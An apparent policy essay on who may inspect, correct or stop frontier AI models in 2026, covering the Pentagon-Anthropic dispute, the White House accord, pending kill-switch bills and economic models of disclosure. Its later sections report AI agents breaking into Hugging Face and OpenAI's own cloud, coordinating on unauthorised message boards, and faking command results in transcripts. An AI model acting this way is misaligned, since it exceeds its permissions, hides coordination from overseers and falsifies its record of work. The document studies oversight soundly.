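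The law provides some checks. Before excluding a supplier under Section 3252, the secretary must decide in writing that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and must explain the risk to committees in Congress. Hegseth's letters to the committees did not describe any alternatives he had considered. Courts can review the decision afterwards, although judges often defer to the executive on national security. In April the appeals court refused to suspend the designation, contrasting a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company with judicial interference in military procurement during "an active military conflict".

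The department also tests each new Claude model before using it. It gives the model prompts that mimic real tasks and compares the answers with those of people and other models. Anthropic does not supervise these tests, which let the department check the company's claims, as any buyer of military equipment needs to do. But the tests measure whether the model works for the department, so a surveillance system could pass all of them and still collect more about Americans than the public would accept.

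Independent oversight would require someone outside the department to see how it used the model. Anthropic's contract did not provide for this, and neither would a contract permitting all lawful uses. Under either contract, only the department could check whether it was following the terms that the two sides spent months arguing over.

The dispute may also make developers less candid. A Trump-aligned think tank urged the court not to rehear the case and cited Anthropic's statements about the threats frontier models pose (Foretek (2026), *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*). If the government can use a developer's published warnings to help exclude it, developers have a reason to publish fewer of them.

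### Agreement on security

Even during the dispute, Anthropic and the department shared a strong interest in protecting model weights and keeping dangerous capabilities from adversaries. Anthropic had already gone through 18 months of vetting to get a Top Secret facility clearance. The company was not opposed to military power, since its terms let the military use Claude for offensive cyber operations.

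The two sides continued to cooperate on Mythos. In April Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which uses the model to find and fix weaknesses in important software. The company briefed senior officials before anyone outside it could use Mythos, and later gave government partners access. Classified testing also benefits both sides, because the department can try a model on scenarios it cannot show a company, and the developer gets feedback on the model's performance.

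This common interest may extend to delays in public release, but less so to pauses in training. Mythos did not reach the general public until June, but some agencies reportedly began using it in April. A defence ministry may well welcome a wait that gives its own staff a model first. A pause in training, however, postpones the ministry's next model along with everyone else's. Anthropic's six-week delay was partly meant to protect its weights, an aim the department shares, but a ministry worried about China's progress might prefer to improve security while training continued.

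Public deliberation is even harder to combine with security. Developers and ministries protect weights and dangerous capabilities by limiting who knows about them, and the results of classified tests can't inform a public debate. Some secrecy is justified, since publishing a model's best cyberattacks would help attackers. But people could discuss the limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons without learning how Claude worked or what it could attack, and in his memo, Michael still treated Anthropic's public statements about those limits as part of the security risk.

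## Who may inspect a model and who may stop it

The laws that the Department of War used against Anthropic let it exclude a supplier, but they don't let anyone inspect how a company trains its models or make it repair one. Oversight of development depends on five other powers: to see a developer's documents, to test a model, to work inside the company, to order corrections, and to stop training or release. An overseer can hold each power by law or only with the developer's consent. Governments and developers mostly agree about inspection by consent, but much less about who could force a developer to stop.

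### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence relies entirely on consent. Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the accord's four "layers of controls and audits". On 3 December, officials and the companies set dates for the four layers, according to CNA (2026).

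| Layer | What each company agreed to do | Milestone |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and ensure that they don't hack other systems | Announce a process by 31 December 2026 and have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and fix any problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
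| External auditor | Have an outsider assess whether the controls work | Hire the auditor by 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | Receive the reports and ensure that the company fixes problems | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance |

The external auditor assesses only whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what it intends. An auditor could therefore truthfully report that a weak control works as designed. Companies are also to hire their auditors a month before they need to have minimum standards for the auditors to check.

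Business Standard notes that the accord names no common auditor and no testing method. The companies are to develop standards together, so for now each of the six audits could measure something different. If an auditor finds a fault, the company's own board committee is responsible for getting it fixed, and no official can order the repair.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said the companies would be "policing each other", as Scribner, Mills and Curi reported in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (2026). But the auditors report to the board of the company they audit, so rivals may never learn the findings. Some companies were already taking some of the steps in the accord, according to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, so signing may have required little change. The signatories did accept that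 it may later "make sense to codify" the steps in law.

Voluntary commitments can also weaken when the government that asked for them leaves office. In July 2023 the Biden administration published safety commitments from leading AI companies. After Trump won the 2024 election, FedScoop contacted 16 signatories for *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here*. Only some explicitly said they would keep the commitments, and Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. These responses don't show that any company broke its commitments. A review earlier in 2024 had found progress on security testing, but less on public reporting of what systems could do.

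### Documents and tests

The European Commission has the broadest legal power to inspect. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand a developer's documents and evaluate a model itself or appoint outside experts to do it. Under the act, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations is presumed to pose a systemic risk, and its developer must assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents.

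American states have mainly required documents, though Illinois's SB 315 will also require annual audits. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that Anthropic supported the Illinois law and those of California and New York.

Two California bills introduced in 2025 concern who checks AI systems. AB 1405 would create a state register of AI auditors and rules for their conduct. SB 813, in its original form, would have let the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify models, and given developers of certified models a defence against some injury lawsuits. A private body could have withdrawn its certificate, which would have ended the defence but not taken the model off the market. The defence conflicts with Amodei's view that compliance should not shield a company from liability.

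Federal testing of AI models in the United States still depends on developers' consent. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May 2026 to let the government test their models. The 30-day review under Trump's June executive order is also voluntary. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in August the White House went over the details with the leading developers but kept the rulebook private, which displeased smaller developers. A developer can't easily prepare for a test whose rules it hasn't seen, so the secrecy favours the leading developers.

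### Working inside a developer

A tester who receives a finished model learns little about how the developer's staff used it before release, or whether they ignored a warning. An embedded evaluator, who has nearly the same access as an employee, could find out.

This kind of access also suits the way AI systems are changing. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) point out that a system's capabilities and risks increasingly depend on the software around the model and the computing power used to run it. They propose regulating the large companies that build these systems rather than particular models or uses, as American law already does in finance and insurance. Their approach would require someone to monitor the companies themselves.

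No law yet requires developers to accept embedded evaluators. Anthropic has done so voluntarily, and OpenAI has promised to do the same. METR, one of the organisations involved, has been assessing Anthropic's models and safety practices since October. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* says METR reported in November that they were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* records that METR also questioned the methods behind Anthropic's risk report, while agreeing that the risk was low. Evaluators can therefore publish awkward findings about a company that invited them in.

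The company decides what happens after an inspection. Amodei compared the arrangement to bank supervision, but Karpf (2026) replies in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank supervisors are effective only because the government backs them with serious penalties. METR can embarrass Anthropic, but it can't fine the company or close down a project. Making evaluators compulsory, as Amodei now proposes, would stop a company from sending them away, but they would still need a regulator that could act on their findings.

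### Ordering corrections and stopping a model

If the European Commission finds a fault, it can ask the developer to correct it, and can restrict the model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $50 billion in revenue would face a maximum of $1.5 billion, while California caps fines at $1 million. Because the Commission's powers concern the European market, they give it no clear way to stop a company from training a model in California.

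No American law was written to let officials stop a frontier model, but in June 2026 they used export controls to do so. Anthropic halted access to two models on 12 June. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and access returned the next day, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. Export law governs who may receive a technology, so it was a roundabout way to address a safety problem. Its use left outsiders with little idea of what standard the models had failed to meet or what had changed by the end of the month.

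Two House bills from July 2026 would create explicit powers to stop a model. In October Anthropic circulated its own draft bill, which would limit such a power more tightly.

| | EU AI Act | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | Anthropic's October draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Enforceable since August 2026 | Pending | Pending | Circulated to lawmakers |
| Who decides | European Commission | Secretary of Commerce | Department of Homeland Security | A federal judge in Washington, at the Commerce Department's request |
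| Grounds | Commission finds it necessary and appropriate | "Imminent catastrophic risk" | A reported incident | Imminent threat of death or severe injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage |
| What can be stopped | Supply in the EU | Work on the model | Operation of the system | Release or use of the model |

The AI Kill Switch Act would cover systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned their operator at least $500 million the year before, according to Broadband Breakfast. Homeland Security would have 90 days to write rules requiring companies to keep the ability to shut these systems down. Companies would have to report incidents within 15 days, and the department could then order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting the Commerce Department and intelligence officials.

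The bill might not have covered the incident that prompted it. Lieu and Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The bill covers only systems offered to outsiders, and only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The break-in began during a structured test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. An attack by a new model might also fall outside the bill, because the model would have no revenue from the previous year.

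Penalties would reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue averages about $185 million a day, most of it from recent models. If a shutdown order covered its best-selling model, paying the fine could cost the company less than obeying, at least until a court stepped in. A fine set as a share of the system's revenue would avoid this problem.

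### What Anthropic and OpenAI have proposed

Amodei argued in his June essay that transparency rules alone were no longer enough. He wanted government to regulate frontier models somewhat as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. A qualified outsider would test each model for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Government could then block or reverse a release. He limited this power to those four dangers and asked for safeguards against political favouritism. Axios judged in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* that his ideas went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering.

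Anthropic published a legislative framework with Dario Amodei's essay. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* gives the framework's thresholds as 10²⁵ operations for training, and $500 million in revenue or $1 billion in research spending for the developer. Companies that meet these thresholds would publish a risk report at least every six months, report serious incidents within 15 days, and hire an independent evaluator with no financial ties to them. Evaluators would be rated and assigned to stop companies from choosing the most lenient one.

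The October draft was weaker on the power to stop a model. It set the threshold at 50 casualties or $1 billion and accepted only three causes: a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its creator's control. An evaluator who found an imminent threat would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department, which would then have to persuade a judge. The draft barred every other department and official from suspending a model's development, deployment or internal use. Developers could pay their evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. The draft would also have overridden some state laws.

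Anthropic had reasons to want a judge involved. It had lost access to two models in June without a court hearing, and the Pentagon had punished it over a contract dispute. A company with that experience could sincerely want the government to have the power to stop dangerous models and still distrust the officials who would use it. But a judge can protect a company from arbitrary decisions even if the law doesn't require the danger to be imminent. By the time anyone can prove an imminent threat of 50 deaths, it may be too late to do much. Mowshowitz thought the draft was stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some ways and weaker in others, but not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would displace state laws.

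Amodei's outline of 30 November went further than either earlier proposal. It has five parts, which La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* lists:

- Developers would assess a model's risks before training it or using it internally, as well as before release.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test and audit models, with authority to block those that pose unacceptable risks.
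- Embedded evaluators would check safety controls from inside the company.
- Developers would wait, possibly for 60 to 90 days, before using a new frontier model to build more capable ones.
- Regulators could block the training or use of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety measures had improved to match.

Federal law would set minimum requirements that states could exceed, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). This reversed one of the October draft's most disputed features.

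The waiting period is the most unusual of the five proposals. Amodei compares it to a control rod, the device that slows a nuclear reaction. Suppose a developer needs six months to build each model with the help of the previous one. A 60-day wait would lengthen the cycle to about eight months. If AI later cut the building time to one month, the wait would make the cycle about three months instead of one. However fast building became, a 90-day wait would allow at most about four generations a year, and Anthropic's own 14-day trial would allow at most 26.

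The same arithmetic supports the main criticism, which is that development could still speed up greatly with a wait of this length. A three-month cycle is twice as fast as a six-month one. According to Common Dreams (2026), Andrew Yoon of the safety nonprofit CivAI said that nothing Amodei proposed would prevent such an acceleration. Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that regulators could lengthen the wait, so the effect would depend heavily on whether they dared to. The developer could also keep using its older models for research during the wait.

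Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI agreed with much of the outline but doubted that Anthropic would lobby for it. He pointed out that the October draft, the only federal bill the company had supported, attempted none of what the essay describes. He suggested writing the strong bill and asking Anthropic to support or oppose it in public. That would be a fair test, because Amodei has promised to make passing the five principles one of his top priorities. Amodei has already answered similar criticism by listing sacrifices the company has made, such as delaying Mythos and refusing the Pentagon's terms. These are good evidence that Anthropic will sometimes give up money for safety, but weaker evidence that it will accept someone else having the power to make it do so.

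A company can favour mandatory tests and still want to make the final decision on release itself. In June, OpenAI published a blueprint for federal law. *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) reports that the blueprint would write recent and pending state laws into federal law and require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to test models before release, but would not let the testers block a model. Reuters reported that on 9 September, during the Senate's inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI called for mandatory national regulation.

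### A ban, or almost no new rules

Supporters of a ban, such as the one in Sanders and Casar's bill, think inspection cannot do what its advocates want. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, researchers at the AI Futures Project, argue that judging models case by case is bound to fail because nobody can reliably determine how dangerous a model could become. They say companies might then carry on as before "with a stamp of approval".

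The power to block a model is only as good as the tests behind it. An inspector who can't tell a safe model from a dangerous one will approve some dangerous models and give the public false confidence in them. A ban would only partly avoid this problem, because officials would still need to decide whether a system counted as superintelligent and inspect developers to make sure that nobody was building one. A ban set well below the dangerous level would leave more room for error, but it would also forbid some systems that would have been safe.

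At the other end of the debate, Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted* proposed in October 2025 that Congress leave AI development unregulated for now. Victims would seek compensation in court under existing liability law. Large developers would have to publish how they evaluate and reduce risks, and states could not pass certain kinds of AI law for three years. Even this proposal makes the first of the five powers compulsory. It relies on lawsuits for the rest, but a developer can't pay in full for a catastrophe whose damages exceed its assets.

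In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock look for a policy that both optimists and pessimists could accept. They propose that governments collect information, protect whistleblowers, build the capacity to test models and write definitions that officials can update quickly, but avoid heavy rules for now. They expect this to cost taxpayers some money and companies very little. This approach makes most sense if the danger becomes clear gradually. In a sudden crisis, an agency might know that it should stop a model but have to wait for Congress to give it the power to do so.

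### Where agreement ends

The table shows what each government body or company now holds, accepts or proposes.

| Power | European Commission | Trump administration | Pending House bills | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| See documents | Has it by law | By consent, though it is considering mandatory incident reports | Required | Wants it required | Wants it required |
| Test a model | Has it by law | By consent | Outside audits required | Wants it required | Wants it required before release |
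| Work inside the company | Can appoint experts for an evaluation | External auditors, by consent | Outside auditors | Wants it required | Accepts it by consent |
| Order corrections | Has it by law | Leaves it to company boards | Homeland Security could order a slowdown | Wants development to depend on better safety | Signed the accord, which leaves it to boards |
| Stop training or release | Can remove a model from the EU market | Has used export controls | Commerce or Homeland Security could do it | Wants it in Amodei's essays, with tight limits in its draft bill | Its June blueprint gives testers no veto |

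Google, Meta and xAI have said less about binding federal powers. All three signed the accord, and Google and xAI let the government test their models, but the three had already split over the EU's code of practice.

Agreement weakens as the powers become stronger. Almost everyone accepts published safety documents, and both OpenAI and Anthropic now accept compulsory tests. Fewer support letting an outsider order a change, and fewer still support letting an outsider stop a model. OpenAI's blueprint goes no further than testing. Anthropic's proposals cover all five powers, but the only bill it has circulated would make the last of these very hard to use.

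This pattern seems to depend more on how much developers would lose by complying than on whether a rule is legally binding. OpenAI and Anthropic have accepted binding disclosure laws in California and New York, which cost them little, while Anthropic's embedded evaluators go well beyond what any law requires. Publishing an extra report takes some staff time, but having to withdraw its newest model could cost a developer most of its sales.

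The administration doesn't fit the pattern either, since it prefers self-policing but has restricted one company's models and excluded that company from defence work. Officials evidently want to be able to stop a model but have shown less interest in a law defining when they may do so. Anthropic would accept being stopped under such a law, partly because it could otherwise be stopped without one. Even if the two sides agree that somebody should hold this power, a bill could still fail because they disagree about who should decide and how much proof to require.

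### Why a weak rule can make AI less safe

A compromise that imposes light duties on the wrong companies could be worse than no law. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) model a developer that builds a general-purpose system and a specialist that adapts it, for instance into a medical screening tool. The regulator first sets minimum safety levels for one or both companies. The companies then agree how to share the revenue before the developer builds the system and the specialist adapts it.

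In the simplest version, revenue depends only on the final level of safety. The developer brings the system to safety level *β*₀, and the specialist raises it to *β*₁. Their profits are

developer: *δrβ*₁ − *c*₀*β*₀²

specialist: (1 − *δ*)*rβ*₁ − *c*₁(*β*₁ − *β*₀)²

where *r* is the revenue from each unit of safety, *δ* is the developer's share of it, and *c*₀ and *c*₁ set the cost of safety work. The squares mean that each further unit of work costs more than the last.

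The table applies these formulas to invented numbers, with *r* at 8, both costs at 1 and the revenue split fixed at half each.

| Minimum safety level | Developer's safety work | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 4 | 12 | 12 |
| 3.5 for the specialist | 0 | 3.5 | 14 | 1.75 |
| 3 for the developer | 3 | 5 | 11 | 16 |
| 3 for the developer and 6 for the specialist | 3 | 6 | 15 | 15 |

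In this example, each company does 2 units of safety work when there is no rule, for a total of 4. If a rule requires only the specialist to bring the product to 3.5, the developer can stop its safety work, because the specialist must reach that level regardless of what the developer does. The developer then saves its costs and still collects half the revenue, while final safety falls to 3.5 even though both companies obey the law. A minimum below 3 changes nothing, because the developer earns more by continuing its own work. A minimum between 3 and 4 makes the product less safe, and one above 4 makes it safer but leaves the specialist no profit.

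Laufer and colleagues prove that this can happen whenever, without regulation, the developer does some safety work and the specialist makes a profit. If the developer did no safety work, it would have nothing to cut. If the specialist had no profit to spare, it would abandon the product when the developer handed it more work.

The last row is more encouraging for anyone trying to write a law that developers will support. Suitable minimums for both companies raise safety, and each company earns more than it would with no rule. Each wanted the other to do more safety work but couldn't rely on it to do so, and the law solves this by requiring that work from both. A minimum for the developer alone also improves safety but costs the developer money, so a developer might oppose that rule and support the stricter one that covers both companies.

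The frontier bills in Congress avoid the backfiring problem because they bind developers directly. The EU's law is written to cover both groups, but its high-risk duties have been postponed, so for now it resembles the third row more than the fourth.

The model assumes that a specialist can supply the safety work a developer leaves out. That is plausible for a medical chatbot that gives bad advice, since the specialist can add checks, but not for stolen model weights or an AI model that breaks into other companies' systems before any specialist receives it. Rules against those dangers have to bind the developer. The shared gain in the last row also depends on customers paying more for a safer product. If they won't, for example because most of the harm would fall on other people, the same rule would cost both companies money and give both a reason to oppose it.

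## When one side can believe the other's information

Even a rule that binds developers depends on someone outside the company judging how dangerous a model is, and the company usually knows the most about that. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) points out that regulators typically can't see a model's training data, design or weights, or how the developer trained it. Developers often protect this information as trade secrets. Officials can ask whether a model is safe, but a developer that wants to release it has a reason to say yes. How much officials learn from the answer depends on how far their aims differ from the developer's and whether anyone can check the answer.

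### Claims that nobody can check

Economists call a statement "cheap talk" if the speaker gives up nothing by making it and nobody can verify it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) studies a sender who knows something and a receiver who hears the sender's message and then makes a decision that affects both.

Suppose the sender is a developer and the receiver is a government. The safety of a new AI model is *θ*, a number between 0 (very dangerous) and 1 (very safe), with every value equally likely. Only the developer knows *θ*. The government chooses how permissive to be, *a*, on the same scale. It wants *a* to equal *θ*, while the developer wants *a* to be higher by *b*. Their losses are

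government: (*a* − *θ*)²

developer: (*a* − *θ* − *b*)²

If *b* is 0.05 and the government believes any number it hears, a developer whose model has a safety of 0.60 will report 0.65. The government will expect this and subtract 0.05, so the developer will add more, and soon the government will learn nothing from exact numbers.

Vaguer messages can survive because a small exaggeration is no longer possible. A developer that wants to overstate its model's safety must jump to the next message, which may lead to a policy more permissive than even the developer wants. The boundary between two messages falls where the developer would be equally happy with either. Wolitzky (2024), in *Cheap Talk*, shows that the boundaries follow

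*θ*ₙ₊₁ = 2*θ*ₙ − *θ*ₙ₋₁ + 4*b*

This makes each range of safety wider than the one below it by 4*b*. When *b* is 0.05, each range is 0.2 wider than the last, so at most three fit between 0 and 1. They run from 0 to 0.13, 0.13 to 0.47, and 0.47 to 1.

The developer might call these ranges "dangerous", "doubtful" and "safe". The government knows the model's safety to within 0.13 if it hears "dangerous", but only to within 0.53, a range four times as wide, if it hears "safe". "Safe" is less informative because developers with mediocre models would like the government to think their models are safe, so the message has to cover many of those models too. No developer with a safe model wants the government to think it is dangerous.

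| Gap between the two sides (*b*) | Most messages the government can tell apart | Range of the worst message | Range of the best message |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0 to 0.02 | 0.74 to 1 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0 to 0.13 | 0.47 to 1 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0 to 0.30 | 0.30 to 1 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0 to 0.10 | 0.10 to 1 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |

At a gap of 0.20, all the developer can credibly do is confess that its model is in the most dangerous tenth. At 0.25 it can convey nothing. These are upper limits, because the government may also ignore everything it hears, and then the developer has no reason to choose its words carefully. (Kono and Kandori (2021) found mistakes in the original proof that such ranges exist, but confirmed the result.)

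Both sides lose when they can't communicate. With *b* at 0.05, the three messages remove about 81% of the government's uncertainty, measured as variance, and the developer's average loss falls by as much as the government's. A developer therefore has some reason to welcome anything that brings its aims closer to the government's. Liability for harm to outsiders would do this, so it could make the developer's claims more believable even without an inspector.

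A developer's admission of risk is credible only because it hurts the developer. Anthropic's warning about Mythos also brought the company publicity, which makes the warning a little less convincing than an admission with no such benefit. If a developer is more cautious than the government, the pattern reverses and its warnings become the vague messages. The Department of War could reasonably have discounted Anthropic's view that Claude was too unreliable for autonomous weapons, because Anthropic also had other objections to the department's terms.

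In its report on the July break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also gained administrator-level access to part of its own cloud infrastructure, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). This admission is easier to believe than an assurance that the company's new safeguards will work, because it is embarrassing. However, a company can admit one embarrassing fact and still leave out a worse one.

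A government can still believe some of what a developer says, even if the developer wants a sale above all else. Wolitzky gives the example of a seller with two goods and a buyer who wants at most one. If the seller makes the same profit on either, it can honestly say which is better, and this raises the chance of a sale from one half to two thirds. Similarly, an agency choosing between two models from the same company could trust the company's ranking if both were about equally profitable, even if the agency distrusted everything the company said about whether to buy at all.

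### Claims that a developer can prove

Sometimes a developer can stay silent but can't lie, because an expert can check the records it would have to hand over. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in 1981 that companies in this position have a strong incentive to disclose, as *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) explains.

Suppose that models' safety is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and that every developer wants the government to think its model as safe as possible. If the government assumed that a silent developer had an average model, at 0.5, every developer above 0.5 would publish its results. The silent ones would then average 0.25, so those above 0.25 would publish too. This would continue until the government assumed that any silent developer had the worst possible model. Economists call this process unravelling, and it happens without any law requiring developers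 to publish.

In practice, developers do keep results to themselves, partly because publishing them may take weeks of staff time, reveal a trade secret or help an attacker. If these drawbacks are as bad for a developer as a fall of 0.1 in the government's estimate, those with models below 0.2 will say nothing. A developer at exactly 0.2 gains nothing by publishing, because 0.2 minus 0.1 for the drawbacks is 0.1, the same as the average for silent models.

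The government may also not know whether the developer has run the test, so silence could mean that there are no results to disclose. If the government thinks there is an even chance that the developer ran it, developers with results below about 0.41 can stay silent and pass for those with no results. If the government is 90% sure, only those below 0.24 can. A law requiring developers to run a particular test and record that they had done so would therefore make silence more revealing, even if the results stayed private. Without such a law, a developer may prefer not to test for a danger it would have to conceal if it found one.

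Disclosure can also help attackers find weak targets. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) describes an AI system that can prove to an attacker that a defender is strong. The system does so whenever it can, so the attacker takes silence to mean that the defender is weak and launches a major attack. Similarly, if all well-protected developers published proof of their security, thieves could infer that the others' model weights were easier to steal. Keeping everyone's security results confidential would protect the weaker developers, but only if the stronger ones couldn't publish theirs.

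### System cards and incident reports

Developers usually release a new model with a system card, a document that describes the model and the tests they ran on it. Much of a system card is closer to unverified claims than to proof, since outsiders often can't repeat the tests or use the version the developer tested. Even if every statement is true, the card may be incomplete, because the developer chose what to include.

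In *What the Seller Won't Tell You*, Milgrom (2008) imagines a furnace salesman whose chart shows that one model has the lowest lifetime cost. The chart may be accurate, but the buyer should wonder which comparisons the salesman left out. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026) applies this theory to AI and notes that suppliers can highlight favourable benchmarks while saying little about limitations or safety risks. If every developer had to report the same tests, a missing result would be much easier to notice.

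Incident reports are easier to check when an incident has an outside victim. Hugging Face itself disclosed the July attack, so OpenAI could hardly have denied that it happened. But OpenAI's agents had been leaving each other messages on unauthorised message boards during training since May. Outsiders learned of this from OpenAI, which described it at a security conference in August.

When reporting is compulsory, a developer that files no report is in effect claiming that it had no serious incident, and officials can punish it if the claim is false. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends such reports as part of an approach it calls "trust but verify". After the July break-in, a letter published by the advocacy group ARI (2026) asked the Trump administration for clear rules on disclosing companies' internal capabilities, tests and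 incidents. These rules would still depend on developers noticing their own incidents, and officials can't fairly infer much from a lack of reports if they don't know how closely a company monitors its agents.

### Tests by the safety institutes

When a safety institute tests a model, the government no longer has to rely on the developer's word for what the test covers. Companies gain from this too. Reich (2025, *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance*), who worked at the US institute under President Joe Biden, thinks the voluntary testing agreements were easy to negotiate because they let companies say they weren't the only ones evaluating their models. The tests might also help a company defend itself if a disaster led to lawsuits.

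Reich worried that people would mistake the tests for a safety certificate. The institute examined a narrow set of dangers, mainly national security threats such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. A good result was evidence about those dangers, but not about the model's ordinary uses.

In Britain, the minister Kanishka Narayan told Parliament in October 2025 that the AI Security Institute had tested more than 30 models since November 2023. Developers give it access voluntarily, and it tests models before and after release (Narayan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*). Three months later he declined to say which companies had submitted their latest models, because the government gives no "running commentary" on testing (Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*). This policy may make developers more willing to take part, but it stops the public from drawing conclusions when one refuses.

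In September 2026, Anthropic withheld its model Mythos 5.1 from the British institute before release, the first time it had left the institute out of such tests, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until the US government had tested them, according to Politico reporting relayed in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. Anthropic said that only certain US organisations could use the model. We can infer very little about how dangerous Mythos 5.1 was from the missing test, which would normally look suspicious, because the company had reasons for withholding the model that were unrelated to the model's safety.

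The campaigner Ed Newton-Rex said the episode showed that an institute that relies on volunteered models "has no teeth", and called for mandatory tests. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* suggests instead that this may have been a single decision, since the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra only days before. Both views may be right. Mandatory tests would give the institute a right to see the next model, but a British law requiring them could still conflict with an American request not to share that model abroad.

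CBS News reported that neither the US government nor the companies have to publish the results of the voluntary 30-day reviews or say who took part. The American center has also stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Officials may therefore know what the tests found, while everyone else has to trust an administration that also wants the industry to grow. In Britain, Parliament's Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained that the institute had taken almost two months to confirm the committee's request for a meeting.

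Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* defends American secrecy about the tests. It argues that the tests give the government early knowledge of hacking abilities it may want to use or defend against, and that nobody can yet certify a model as safe. But neither point explains why the government should hide which companies took part or what dangers the tests covered.

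### What METR and Redwood could see

OpenAI asked two independent organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate how its agents had behaved in the July break-in. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) set out their terms in unusual detail in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

| | What the investigators had | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Six days at OpenAI, over three visits | OpenAI had first planned two days |
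| Questions | Seven, mostly about what the agents did and why | Safeguards, the extent of the breach and OpenAI's planned repairs were out of scope |
| Period | 26 June to 13 July | Earlier incidents in training and later breaches of OpenAI's own systems were out of scope |
| Records | More than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts with the models' reasoning | OpenAI retrieved the data, and they had no direct access to its infrastructure |
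| Models | Free use of GPT-5.6 Sol for analysis | They could not query the internal model that drove the attack |
| People | Nine OpenAI researchers, interviewed in some depth | |
| Publication | They could describe the scope and terms of their work | OpenAI could remove other non-public information, and allowed 30 verbatim excerpts of the models' reasoning |

The investigators took no payment, although they used about $400,000 worth of free computing. They stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it in the report. Such a statement is valuable because OpenAI would have had trouble suppressing an important finding without readers learning that something was missing.

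OpenAI at first supplied about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. When the investigators pointed out gaps, it invited them back and provided almost 1,200 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. To check for missing transcripts, Wijk and colleagues picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcripts of the agents that had written them. They concluded that they had the vast majority of the relevant activity. This kind of check makes selective disclosure much harder, because a company would have to remove matching material from both the messages and the transcripts.

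Some of the records were unreliable. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents made a command appear to produce a result that it hadn't. The cases found were small experiments, but the investigators couldn't rule out better-hidden ones. The theory of verifiable disclosure assumes that disclosed evidence is genuine, but here the models under investigation had altered some of the evidence.

The investigators also knew that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in. They disclosed that this had affected some of their drafting and redaction choices, but stood by their conclusions. Embedded evaluators who need a company's permission to stay face similar pressure.

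OpenAI published its own 37-page report on the same day as the investigators' 91-page report, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Wijk and colleagues had not seen OpenAI's report in advance and did not check its claims. Readers can verify less of OpenAI's report because it quotes almost none of the models' reasoning (*OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*).

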